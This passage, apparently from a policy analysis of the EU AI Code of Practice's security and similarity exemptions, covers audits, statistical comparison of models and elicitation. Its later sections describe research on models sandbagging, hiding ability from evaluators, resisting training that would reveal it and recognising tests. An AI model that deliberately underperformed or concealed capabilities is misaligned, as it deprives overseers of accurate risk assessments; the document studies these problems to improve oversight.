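A first-level audit would probably be enough for a security claim with a wide gap between the two models. A second-level audit would suit a close similarity claim better, because the auditor has to find out what the company knows. Neither level can rule out a determined deception, so an auditor's approval would support a claim without proving it.

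Some of the proposals fit the exemptions closely. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the tests and criteria themselves instead of only validating the company's choices. They also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they are valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A finding that a model is less capable than an open-weight one could lapse whenever the provider trained the model further. This would fill a gap in Commitment 6, which sets out no procedure for a model that no longer qualifies for its exemption.

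Their plan covers companies whose models are at most a year behind the state of the art. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind it, so a closed model slightly weaker than the best open-weight model could still count as frontier AI. The plan would therefore often cover the models whose security exemption is most doubtful, but not the clearly outdated ones.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first US state law of its kind, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU has no equivalent requirement, and the Code mentions third-party auditors only as one possible source of assurance for a company's board. An annual audit would usually come too late to check a comparison before launch. But an auditor could review a sample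 of the year's exemption claims, and a company that expected this would have a reason to keep good records.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published in September 2026. They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's senior risk staff, to speak directly to its board, and to publish their findings after a short, limited redaction process. Several signatories work for evaluation organisations, such as METR and SecureBio. These signatories have no obvious stake in whether a given model passes, but they do have an interest in companies needing evaluators.

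### Notified bodies and equivalent medical devices

EU medical device law has long relied on private organisations, mostly companies, to check comparisons of this kind. One of these organisations, called a "notified body", must certify a higher-risk device before a company can sell it. National authorities designate and monitor notified bodies, but the manufacturer chooses which one to use and pays its fees.

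Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a manufacturer normally has to test an implant or another device in the highest risk class in a clinical investigation, which is a study on patients. It can skip the investigation if it shows that the device is equivalent to one already on the market. The two must be so alike in their technical, biological and clinical characteristics that there is no clinically significant difference in safety or performance. The notified body reviews that claim before the device goes on sale.

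The rules are stricter if the other device belongs to a different company. The two manufacturers must have a contract that gives the newcomer full and continuing access to the other device's technical file. The original clinical evaluation must also have met the requirements of the 2017 regulation. A company has little reason to open its files to a competitor, so this route is hard to use.

The similarity exemption is looser on each of these points. A signatory needs "sufficient visibility" into a rival's model but not a contract, and it can use an older reference model that nobody has assessed under the Code. Above all, no outside body has to agree with the comparison. But the contract rule would make little sense for the security exemption, because anyone can already test an open-weight model.

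Notified bodies have also had serious failures. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the faults of a recalled one and found a notified body prepared to approve its design. A manufacturer could also try another body if the first seemed too strict. The 2017 regulation forbids manufacturers from applying to two bodies at once for the same assessment and requires them to disclose earlier applications that they withdrew or that a body refused. Assessors' pay cannot depend on the results of their assessments, and a lead auditor should not normally inspect the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

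These stricter rules contributed to a shortage of qualified bodies. About 20 had qualified when the regulation took effect in May 2021, compared with about 80 under the old system a decade earlier. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications and the bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. The EU then gave manufacturers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates. In December 2025, the Commission proposed further changes to make the system simpler and cheaper.

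The experience with notified bodies supports outside review of a comparison, but it also shows the risk of making that review compulsory before there are enough reviewers. The AI Office could first require review for the closest similarity claims, then extend the requirement as more evaluators qualify.

### Payment, capacity, access and responsibility

An evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to please the company that pays it. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop their accounting frauds, as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. AI evaluators are especially exposed because so few companies develop models with systemic risk that losing one client could threaten an evaluator's survival.

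The signatories of the open letter would forbid payments that depend on the findings, as well as other significant business between the evaluator and the company. This would remove the most obvious incentives to favour the company, but evaluators might still hope to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay evaluators. For example, providers could contribute to a common fund, and the AI Office, rather than the provider, could choose an evaluator for each claim and pay it from the fund.

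Microsoft is right to complain that evaluators are scarce, and the audits in Illinois will probably increase demand for them from 2028. But checking a comparison takes less time than evaluating a model from scratch, and checking a security claim does not always require deep expertise in every risk. Common methods would also help. UK AISI describes new international guidance for third-party evaluators on making results comparable, including the settings used to run a model and the rules for scoring its answers.

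Limited access to models has been a greater obstacle than a shortage of money or evaluators. Brundage and colleagues report that in December 2025 most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can. Companies arranged deeper access through confidential contracts and could influence what the evaluators published.

The Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and forbids them to store or analyse an evaluator's test runs without permission. After release, a signatory cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. A successful similarity claim removes the duty to provide most of this access, so any outside check of such claims would need its own access rule.

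An outside check can also make it less clear who is to blame for a mistake. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the EU held that notified bodies had no general duty to inspect devices or make unannounced visits, though they had to act on evidence that something was wrong. French courts have since held TÜV Rheinland negligent, but the German patient whose case had reached the EU court lost. The current regulation requires unannounced inspections. TÜV Rheinland had mostly reviewed documents and procedures, so the case shows why checking a claim about a product may require testing the product itself.

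Commitment 8 of the Code separates managing a risk from giving assurance about it, and the same division could apply to providers and evaluators. The evaluator would sign a statement limited to which versions it tested, on which benchmarks and with what access. The provider would still decide whether to claim the exemption, and the Commission could still fine the provider if the claim led it to breach the Act. The AI Act sets no fine for an evaluator that gets the comparison wrong, so a negligent evaluator would mainly risk a lawsuit under national law or, if the AI Office's scoring goes ahead, a lower score.

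## What "inferior capabilities" could mean in a test

Who should compare two models' capabilities depends partly on how much judgement the comparison requires. If anyone can check the result by running the same test, the provider may as well do the comparison. If the result depends on what the tester chooses to measure, that choice determines which models are exempt, and someone has to be accountable for it.

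Comparing AI models involves both fact and judgement. The number of questions a model answers correctly under stated conditions is a fact, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. But someone must first choose which capabilities to compare, which tests and conditions to use, and how large a gap must be to count. Appendix 2 of the Code settles a few of these choices for the similarity exemption, but Commitment 6 settles none of them for the security exemption.

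### Three readings of "inferior"

A provider could read Commitment 6 in at least three ways. Its model might have to be worse than the open-weight model at everything relevant, on an overall index that combines many tests, or at whatever matters for each systemic risk. The invented scores below show how these readings can lead to different conclusions.

| Test | Closed model A | Closed model B | Open-weight model |
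|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 72% | 60% | 66% |
| Mathematics | 58% | 62% | 75% |
| Dangerous biology | 41% | 42% | 50% |
| Hacking | 37% | 52% | 45% |
| Average | 52% | 54% | 59% |

Both closed models are inferior to the open-weight model on average. Neither is inferior at everything, because A is better at translation and B is better at hacking. If the test counts just biology and hacking, only A is inferior.

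The plural "capabilities" in Commitment 6 arguably means that a model must be worse at everything to be exempt. That would make the exemption almost useless, since nearly every model is better at something. A model could lose the exemption over a slight edge in translation, which gives a thief little reason to steal it. An overall index is easier to use and matches how people usually talk about better and worse models, but a poor score in mathematics can hide a dangerous strength. Under an index, Model B would be exempt even though it is better at hacking than the model anyone can download.

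Judging the model separately for each systemic risk best fits the purpose of Commitment 6, because its security duties exist to keep the systemic risks from theft and leaks acceptable. The main argument against this reading is that the drafters wrote "with regard to a systemic risk" into Appendix 2 but left those words out of Commitment 6, so a provider could reasonably say they meant the two comparisons to differ.

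Even this reading doesn't settle which capabilities to compare or how to measure them. Samwald and colleagues list 14 kinds of capability that can be sources of systemic risk, including hacking, deception, long-term planning, evading human oversight and automating AI research. There are several good tests for hacking, but a model's ability to reason about itself is much harder to score. Translation might matter too, since a model that writes well in more languages could manipulate more people.

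The comparison is also difficult when different open-weight models lead in different areas. Suppose one is better than the provider's model at biology and another is better at hacking. A thief could download both and would gain nothing by stealing the provider's model, so an exemption would serve the clause's purpose. But the wording doesn't support one, because it requires "at least one model" with superior capabilities and neither open-weight model is superior in both areas.

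### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a provider gives its model and an open-weight model a test of 200 questions, and its own model scores 41% against 44%. The 200 questions are only a sample of those the test could have included, and a different sample would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of these chance variations. For the difference between two scores p₁ and p₂ on n questions each, it is

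SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

With these scores, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.41 × 0.59 + 0.44 × 0.56) / 200], or about 4.9 percentage points, which is larger than the observed gap of 3 points.

A statistician can estimate the largest advantage the provider's model could plausibly have by adding 1.645 standard errors to the observed difference. This gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of −3 + 1.645 × 4.9, or about +5. The provider's model scored 3 points lower, but the test does not rule out that it is up to about 5 points better.

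If the scores stayed the same, the provider would need about 1,470 questions to rule out any advantage at this level of confidence. But a model that is truly 3 points weaker would pass a test of that size only about half the time, because its observed gap would often be smaller than 3 points. For an 80% chance of passing, the provider would need about 3,350 questions. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends doing this kind of calculation before running a test, and gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test of a given size can reliably detect.

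Most hacking tests are far smaller than this, because each task can take a model hours. CAISI used two for GLM-5.2, one with 285 challenges and the other with 41 software flaws. On the 285 challenges, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 48.4% and GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%. Given the standard errors CAISI reported, a gap of less than about 7 points would not have shown which model was better. A test of this size can support a claim that one model is much weaker than another, but not that it is slightly weaker.

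#### Comparing answers question by question

The calculation above treats the two scores as if they came from separate tests. In practice both models answer the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard, so part of the chance variation cancels out. Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this "paired" comparison in general, because it gives a more precise result without any extra testing. The variance (the square of the standard error) of the difference between models A and B is

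Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is larger the more the two models succeed and fail on the same questions.

In the example, suppose both models answered the same 70 questions correctly, the provider's model alone got another 12 right, and the open-weight model alone got another 18 right. The scores would still be 41% and 44%, but the standard error would fall from 4.9 to about 2.7 points, and the upper bound from 5 points to 1.5. The provider could then rule out any advantage for its model with about 450 questions instead of 1,470.

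This calculation requires each model's result on every question, which published averages don't include. The provider can get these results for an open-weight model by running it. An official checking the claim should therefore ask for the full list of results, not just the two average scores.

Reported standard errors can also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported standard error of 2.7 points should be between 4.5 and 6.8 points. One common mistake is counting a model's repeated answers to the same question as answers to different questions.

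#### Showing that two models are similar

The similarity exemption allows a model's scores to equal those of its reference "within a negligible margin of error". But a provider cannot meet this condition just by failing to find a difference.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that finding no significant difference may mean that two models are equivalent, or only that the test was too weak to tell them apart. With scores of 41% and 44% on 200 questions, an ordinary significance test would find no difference between the models, whichever one scored higher. On a test of 20 questions, two models scoring around 50% would have to be about 31 points apart before a significance test detected a difference. If "no significant difference" counted as proof of similarity, a provider would therefore do best with the smallest test that would be accepted.

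The standard solution is to set a margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. The paper requires researchers to set it before they see the data, as regulators do for clinical trials. A provider would then show that the upper bound on its model's advantage is below the margin. With a margin of 2 points, the paired example passes because its upper bound is 1.5 points, while the unpaired version fails because its upper bound is about 5.

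A difference can be real and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) tested language models on puzzles in English and Korean, with a margin of 10 points. By that standard, all 12 models that could be usefully compared did about equally well in both languages. More sensitive tests detected a difference for four of them, of at most 4.8 points.

A margin of ten points might be reasonable for comparing languages, but would be hard to call negligible for a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises tying the margin to something concrete instead of picking a round number. For the Code, the margin could be the smallest score increase that would change the provider's estimate of the risk.

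The phrase "negligible margin of error" is ambiguous, but "negligible" implies that the test must be precise enough for the remaining error not to matter. This should rule out reading the phrase as the statistical error of whatever test the provider ran. Under that reading, a smaller test would be easier to pass because its margin would be larger. The separate requirement for a safety margin also supports the stricter reading, because it makes uncertainty count against the provider.

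### Choosing the tests

Even precise tests can mislead if the provider chooses which results to report. If two equally capable models are tested on 20 benchmarks, each will score higher on about ten by chance. The provider could report only the benchmarks on which its own model scored lower, making that model appear clearly less capable.

Appendix 2 blocks this for the similarity exemption by requiring that scores on relevant benchmarks are "all lower than or equal" to the reference model's. Commitment 6 has no such rule. A provider that claims the security exemption could apply the same rule voluntarily, or the AI Office could require it in guidance.

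Without any tolerance, though, the rule would be extremely strict. If a model were equal to the one it was compared with, it would score lower on all 20 independent benchmarks only about once in a million attempts, assuming no ties. A model that was 3 points weaker on every benchmark would also usually fail. If each test had the precision of the paired example, that model would have an 86% chance of scoring lower on any one benchmark, but only about a 5% chance of scoring lower on all 20. A tolerance of 2 points would raise its chance of passing to about 50%.

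The rule therefore gives even an honest provider a reason to run fewer tests or to decide that fewer of them are relevant. Fixing the list of benchmarks before testing would remove much of this incentive. A reasonable tolerance would too, because a provider could then add a benchmark without much fear of losing the exemption through bad luck.

The choice of open-weight model creates a similar problem for the security exemption, because only one has to be better than the provider's. Suppose a provider compares its model with ten open-weight models that are just as capable as its own, and accepts a 5% risk of error each time. The chance that at least one wrongly appears superior can reach 40%. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies such a correction to every comparison a user runs, including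 those the user might prefer not to report.

Published results show how much the choice of benchmarks can affect whether a model counts as inferior. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Anthropic could therefore have pointed to 12 benchmarks on which Fable 5, its flagship at the time, was inferior to a model that Moonshot was about to release for download.

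In a smaller example, CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 used nine benchmarks, and Opus 4.8 scored 0.5 to 2.1 points below GLM-5.2 on three of them, two in mathematics and one in science. Opus 4.8 scored far higher on both hacking tests. Both models scored above 90% on the three tests where Opus 4.8 trailed, so those tests were too easy to show much about which model was more capable. An easy test is useful to a provider that wants to show similarity, because any two good models will get nearly the same score.

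Public tests may also overstate the capabilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public benchmarks understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may work harder to improve their scores on public benchmarks. A provider that relies on public tests may therefore judge its own model inferior to an open-weight model when private tests would show that it is not.

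### What should be equal in the comparison

A model's test score depends on its set-up, including its instructions, tools, computing time and safeguards. The Code of Practice regulates this set-up only for the similarity exemption. Benchmarks used for that exemption must follow Measure 3.2, which requires state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning drawing out a model's full ability. Testers must at least match what a likely attacker could do, for instance by giving the model better tools or extra training. Commitment 6 does not refer to these rules.

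A provider could make its model look inferior by stopping it early in a test, because computing time can affect the result more than the choice of model. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the hacking tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours. When researchers let it retry the tasks it had failed with a budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), it could complete half of the tasks that take experts 10.5 hours.

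Published scores often come from models run at different effort settings. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi points out that Moonshot ran all of Kimi K3's benchmarks at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Fable or Sol use on similar tests. A provider that compared those scores with its own model's scores at an ordinary setting would be measuring effort as well as capability.

An equal budget could mean equal tokens or equal spending. AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens to attack a simulated company network. At list prices, a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could give DeepSeek about 70 times as many tokens as Opus. Equal spending is probably the more realistic comparison for a security claim, though a thief who runs a stolen model on their own computers would not pay the developer's price.

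CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and the models it was compared with as agents using the same basic software and, on most of the longer tasks, the same token budgets. For the capability tests, it used versions of the American models without their usual external filters, but it did not remove the refusals trained into every model. CAISI also warned that its scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in set-up. A provider should therefore test both models itself instead of comparing its own result with somebody else's.

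When the concern is theft, the best comparison may be deliberately unequal. Testers would retrain the provider's model to bring out its dangerous abilities but test the open-weight model as published, as OpenAI did in its gpt-oss study.

Under the single-version rule, a model with a web browser may count as a different version from the same model without one. A provider could then technically compare its weakest version with an open-weight model that has every available tool. To be credible, a security claim should cover the strongest version that someone could build from the weights the provider leaves unprotected.

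### Which models could qualify now

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. They count the time from when the first closed model of similar ability appeared to when the open-weight model did. The estimates below include those in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and one in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

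| Source | Open-weight model | What the estimate covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| thezvi | Kimi K3 | Overall ability | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
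| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models generally | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |

Part of the variation comes from the definition of catching up. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the closed one is not significantly better. By that definition, it finds an average lag of four months, which rises to six if the open-weight model's estimated score has to be higher. The security exemption arguably needs a stricter standard than either, under which the open-weight model is clearly better after allowing for error. The wait for an exemption would therefore probably be longer than six months.

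Closed models that were among the best at release could therefore begin to qualify between six months and a year later, if companies still offer them. Cheaper models could qualify much sooner. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, released on 17 March 2026, scored 148.7 on Epoch AI's index, just ahead of the open-weight Kimi K2.5 at 148.2. Three weeks later, Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which scored 149.9, and Kimi K2.6 followed on 20 April with 151.6. These scores are uncertain by several points, so no one could be sure when GPT-5.4 mini became inferior, or whether it was ahead at release.

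A provider's claim needs a date, because a model that does not qualify at launch may qualify a month later without changing. The provider also needs to keep the test results for the open-weight model it relied on, because several newer ones may have replaced that model by the time an official asks for the results.

Read literally, the Code requires the open-weight model itself to have systemic risk, which would delay many of these exemptions. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 floating-point operations, just under the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, and that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24. A provider whose model is less capable than both might still have no valid comparison, unless the Commission had designated one of them as having systemic risk.

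That would be an odd result, because a thief does not care how much computing power went into a free alternative. The provider could argue that the purpose of the clause should prevail. Kimi K3 may make that argument unnecessary, because it could well be above the threshold. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, according to scaling01. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot has released the weights.

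Few people have the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3, so a smaller stolen model could be more useful to some attackers even if it scored lower on every test. Commitment 6 refers only to capabilities, not to the cost of using them.

Companies whose best model trails the open-weight ones probably benefit most from the exemption. A company that also has a leading closed model must still protect that model and the infrastructure around it, so exempting an older or cheaper model may save it little work. Raising the training-compute threshold would take many of the weaker models out of the strictest rules. In an August 2025 talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos reported that the drafting chairs had publicly suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

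#### Candidates for the similarity exemption

Campos, who founded SaferAI, used Anthropic's three model sizes to explain the similarity exemption. If Anthropic showed that its largest model, Opus, was safe and applied similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, it would have little extra to do for those two.

A model's product tier is most reliable as a guide to its capability within a single generation. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 scored 147.2, above the 144.7 of the more expensive Opus 4.1, which had come out less than two months earlier. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, from a line of faster and cheaper models, scored within half a point of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A smaller or cheaper model is not necessarily weaker, so a company cannot rely on the product name to show that a model is less capable.

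Most new open-weight models would be poor references for this exemption because they would first need a full assessment under the Code, even if they are good references for the security exemption. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed the Code. Unless such a company followed that assessment process anyway, only its older models could serve as references.

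### Whether similar models can form a chain

The similarity exemption tolerates small increases in capability. If each new model could serve as the reference for the next, and each scored 2 points higher than the last, the fifth new model would score 10 points above the model the provider originally assessed in full. Each increase could look negligible, as happened with the chain of hip implants in US medical device law.

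It is unclear whether the Code allows an exempted model to be used as a reference model. The wording of Appendix 2 suggests that an exempted model has not completed the full assessment and so can't be used this way.

A provider could reasonably argue that its model completed the process in the form the Code prescribes for similarly safe models, and that the AI Office has its Model Report. Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluators "unless" the model is similarly safe, so a provider that validly uses this exception has met the appendix's requirements. Measure 1.2 also lets a provider reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

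If chains are allowed, the rule on lost references becomes much weaker. Suppose model C relies on model B, which relies on model A. If new evidence shows that A's risks are unacceptable, the provider has six months to find another reference for B or assess B fully. C may keep its exemption during that time. If B then fails its own assessment, the provider could claim another six months for C. The provider would still have to act on evidence that C itself was dangerous, but it would not automatically have to arrange the outside tests that might produce that evidence.

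The tests also change over time because providers have to use state-of-the-art benchmarks. The comparison between the fourth and fifth models may use none of the tests used to compare the first and second. Nobody could then add up the differences to see how far the latest model had moved from the original.

The AI Office could settle this by stating in guidance that an exempted model cannot be a reference. A milder rule would let providers use the most recent model as the reference but require them to test each new model against the original too, with a single margin for the whole chain. With a total margin of 2 points, the second model in the example above would already fail.

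## Whether a low test score can be trusted

Even a large test on well-chosen benchmarks can understate what a model can do. A model that fails to break into a test network may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of time, lacked a tool, refused the task or held back. Success does show that the model can break in, unless it had already seen the solution. A test score is therefore best read as the minimum the model can do.

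A minimum is useful for the normal purpose of these tests, which is to learn whether a model can do something dangerous. But to claim an exemption by showing that its model is weaker than another, a provider needs a maximum for its own model and a minimum for the other, and the test scores are both minimums. The other model's score is good enough unless the test questions leaked. How reliable the score of the provider's own model is as a maximum depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model to do well.

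Companies usually try to get high test scores because these attract customers, but a low score can save money if it qualifies the model for an exemption. These incentives partly cancel out, since a company can hardly advertise its model as excellent at programming while telling the AI Office that a free model is better at it. But no company advertises how well its model could help someone build a biological weapon, so a low score on that wouldn't hurt sales.

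### How much scores rise with more effort

UK AISI has measured how much a score depends on computing time and the number of attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with larger token budgets than testers normally allow. The models could also submit more than one answer, and in half the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

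| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain from extended budget | Gain from repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
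| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap because extra attempts also use tokens. The researchers counted a model's best answer, even if a later one was worse. Still, a provider that stopped at the usual budget would have understated its model's score by about 12 points on FrontierMath and by almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro. It could not have known the size of either gap without running the longer test.

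On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the models were told whether they were right and 9 points when they were not. Hackers often get such feedback because they can see whether an attack worked. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed 71 hacking challenges with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving at the limit, so even these runs did not show the most any of them could do.

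The score also depends on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which better elicitation changed results on some tasks far more than moving to a newer model did. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR treats its measurements as lower bounds, even though it spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two models. A provider that wanted a low score could skip this work, and it would be hard to prove that it had done so on purpose.

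Refusals lower scores too. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared open-weight models with and without their safeguards, and found that the difference in dangerous capability grew with model size in both families it studied, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The measure was rough, because it combined willingness to answer dangerous questions with accuracy on harmless ones. But if the pattern holds more widely, testing with refusals in place would understate dangerous capability more in a large model than in a small one.

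### What the Code requires of testers

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires testers to minimise the risk that they fail to draw out a model's full capabilities, and the risk that the model deceives them. Samwald and colleagues suggest adjusting computing time, tools and scaffolds, fine-tuning the model and improving the prompts. Testers must match both what likely attackers could do and how customers are expected to use the model. Under Appendix 3.4, they must also have enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a score artificially low.

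The benchmarks behind a similarity claim must meet this standard, although they may be "light-weight". These requirements are awkward to combine, because a light-weight benchmark is presumably quick to run while good elicitation can take weeks. They are probably best read as allowing a short test but still requiring the provider to try hard to get the model's best answers. The provider cannot simply reuse its quick checks from development, since those do not have to follow Appendix 3.

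A provider that claims only the security exemption does not have to follow these rules when comparing the two models, but it must still evaluate its own model fully and put the results in its Model Report. If the report showed 50% on a hacking test and the exemption relied on 40% from a shorter run, the AI Office could ask why. This check works only if the provider uses similar tests for both purposes and the AI Office asks for the evidence behind the exemption.

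Companies differ widely in how much they publish about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute checked eight developers' reports on 2025 models against Appendix 3.2. It found elicitation methods described in the reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none mentioned in those from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Those five may have done elicitation work they did not describe. Only xAI among them is known to have signed the chapter.

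### Equal effort on both models

A gap between two models' scores shows a difference in capability only if the testers worked equally hard on both. A provider that spent three weeks testing the open-weight model and an afternoon testing its own could get a lower score for its own model even if the two were equally capable. If the effort has to be unequal, the provider's own model should get more of it, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss study.

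Identical settings do not guarantee a fair comparison either. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually benefit more from large budgets. As the budget grew on FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving relatively early, while later models mostly continued to improve. A provider that compared a new model with an older reference model could therefore find them similar in a short test and far apart in a long one.

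McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range. For an exemption, the provider would have to show that its model remains less capable at every budget a serious attacker could afford. Even careful public comparisons do not cover all of those budgets. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave each model 1 million tokens on its main hacking test, compared with up to 50 million in UK AISI's challenges. The two institutes used different tasks and counted tokens differently, but CAISI's budget probably covers only the lower part of the range.

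### Detecting hidden ability

A model can also score low because it is sandbagging. The developer may have trained it to, or the model may do it to serve a goal of its own. Sandbagging can also happen by accident, for example when training meant to remove dangerous knowledge only suppresses it. An honest provider could then report a low score without knowing that someone who stole the model could recover the suppressed ability.

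*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well experts can detect hidden ability. One team at UK AISI prepared five models, two of which hid ability by underperforming on at least one test by 10 percentage points or more. Some of the five also had odd, harmless habits meant to cause false alarms. A second team had to identify the models that hid ability without knowing how the first team had trained them.

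| Phase | Methods the second team could use | Time limit | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading transcripts, trying different prompts, examining internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | Additional training of the models | 80 further person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the team was more than 90% confident that each of the three ordinary models was sandbagging. It was also confident that only one model was fit for release, but that model was a sandbagger. Better prompts raised the other sandbagger's score on a hacking test by 8 points, which made the team rightly suspicious of it. Measurements of the models' internal activity would have led to somewhat better answers, but they also produced false alarms, so the team did not rely on them much.

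Training worked best. A single correct example from the test restored both sandbaggers to full performance, although the team ran out of time to try this on one of them, and the researchers confirmed that result only afterwards. The same training sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

This is a serious problem for anyone trying to catch sandbagging, but a smaller one for an exemption claim. The AI Office does not need to know why a model's score rose after training. The higher score is the relevant one either way, because a thief could give the model the same training. Testers could train both models in the same way and compare the results.

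Detecting sandbagging is still useful because, as UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out, a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. Such deception would matter for a similarity claim, because the provider must have no reasonable grounds to believe that the new model is materially riskier than its reference.

The exercise cannot provide a general detection rate, because it involved only ten models, five of them in a practice round, and a single team trying to detect sandbagging. Researchers had also trained the sandbagging models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might. Models that sandbag without being trained to could be easier or harder to detect. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studies models that resist the training meant to reveal their abilities. Such resistance would undermine the exercise's most successful detection method.

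Training also needs a correct example, which is hard to produce for messy, open-ended tasks. According to UK AISI, the most promising methods require deeper access than outside evaluators often get. The provider always has this access to its own model, so it is best placed to find hidden ability, but it also has the least to gain from finding it.

The simpler method of asking the model has not worked well either. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 questions about sandbagging to ordinary models. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly admitted to it in three answers, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B in six.

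The other method comes from clinical psychology, where testers look for patients who exaggerate their problems. Someone who guesses on a test of 200 questions with four options each should get about 50 right. A score below 40 would suggest that they know the answers and are avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to do badly, but their scores did not fall below chance. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), looked for unusual patterns in the answers instead, and warned that a sophisticated model might defeat that check too. A below-chance test would also miss a model that scored 41% when it could have scored 50%, and a gap of that size could be enough to win an exemption.

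There is little sign so far that models released by major companies sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in ordinary capability tests without being told to. UK AISI searched its past test runs across many models and tasks for overt signs of sandbagging and found none, though it did find some indirect refusals and some models that seemed aware they were being tested. The search could have missed well-hidden cases. For now, a low score is more likely to come from weak testing than from sandbagging.

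### Whether models recognise a test

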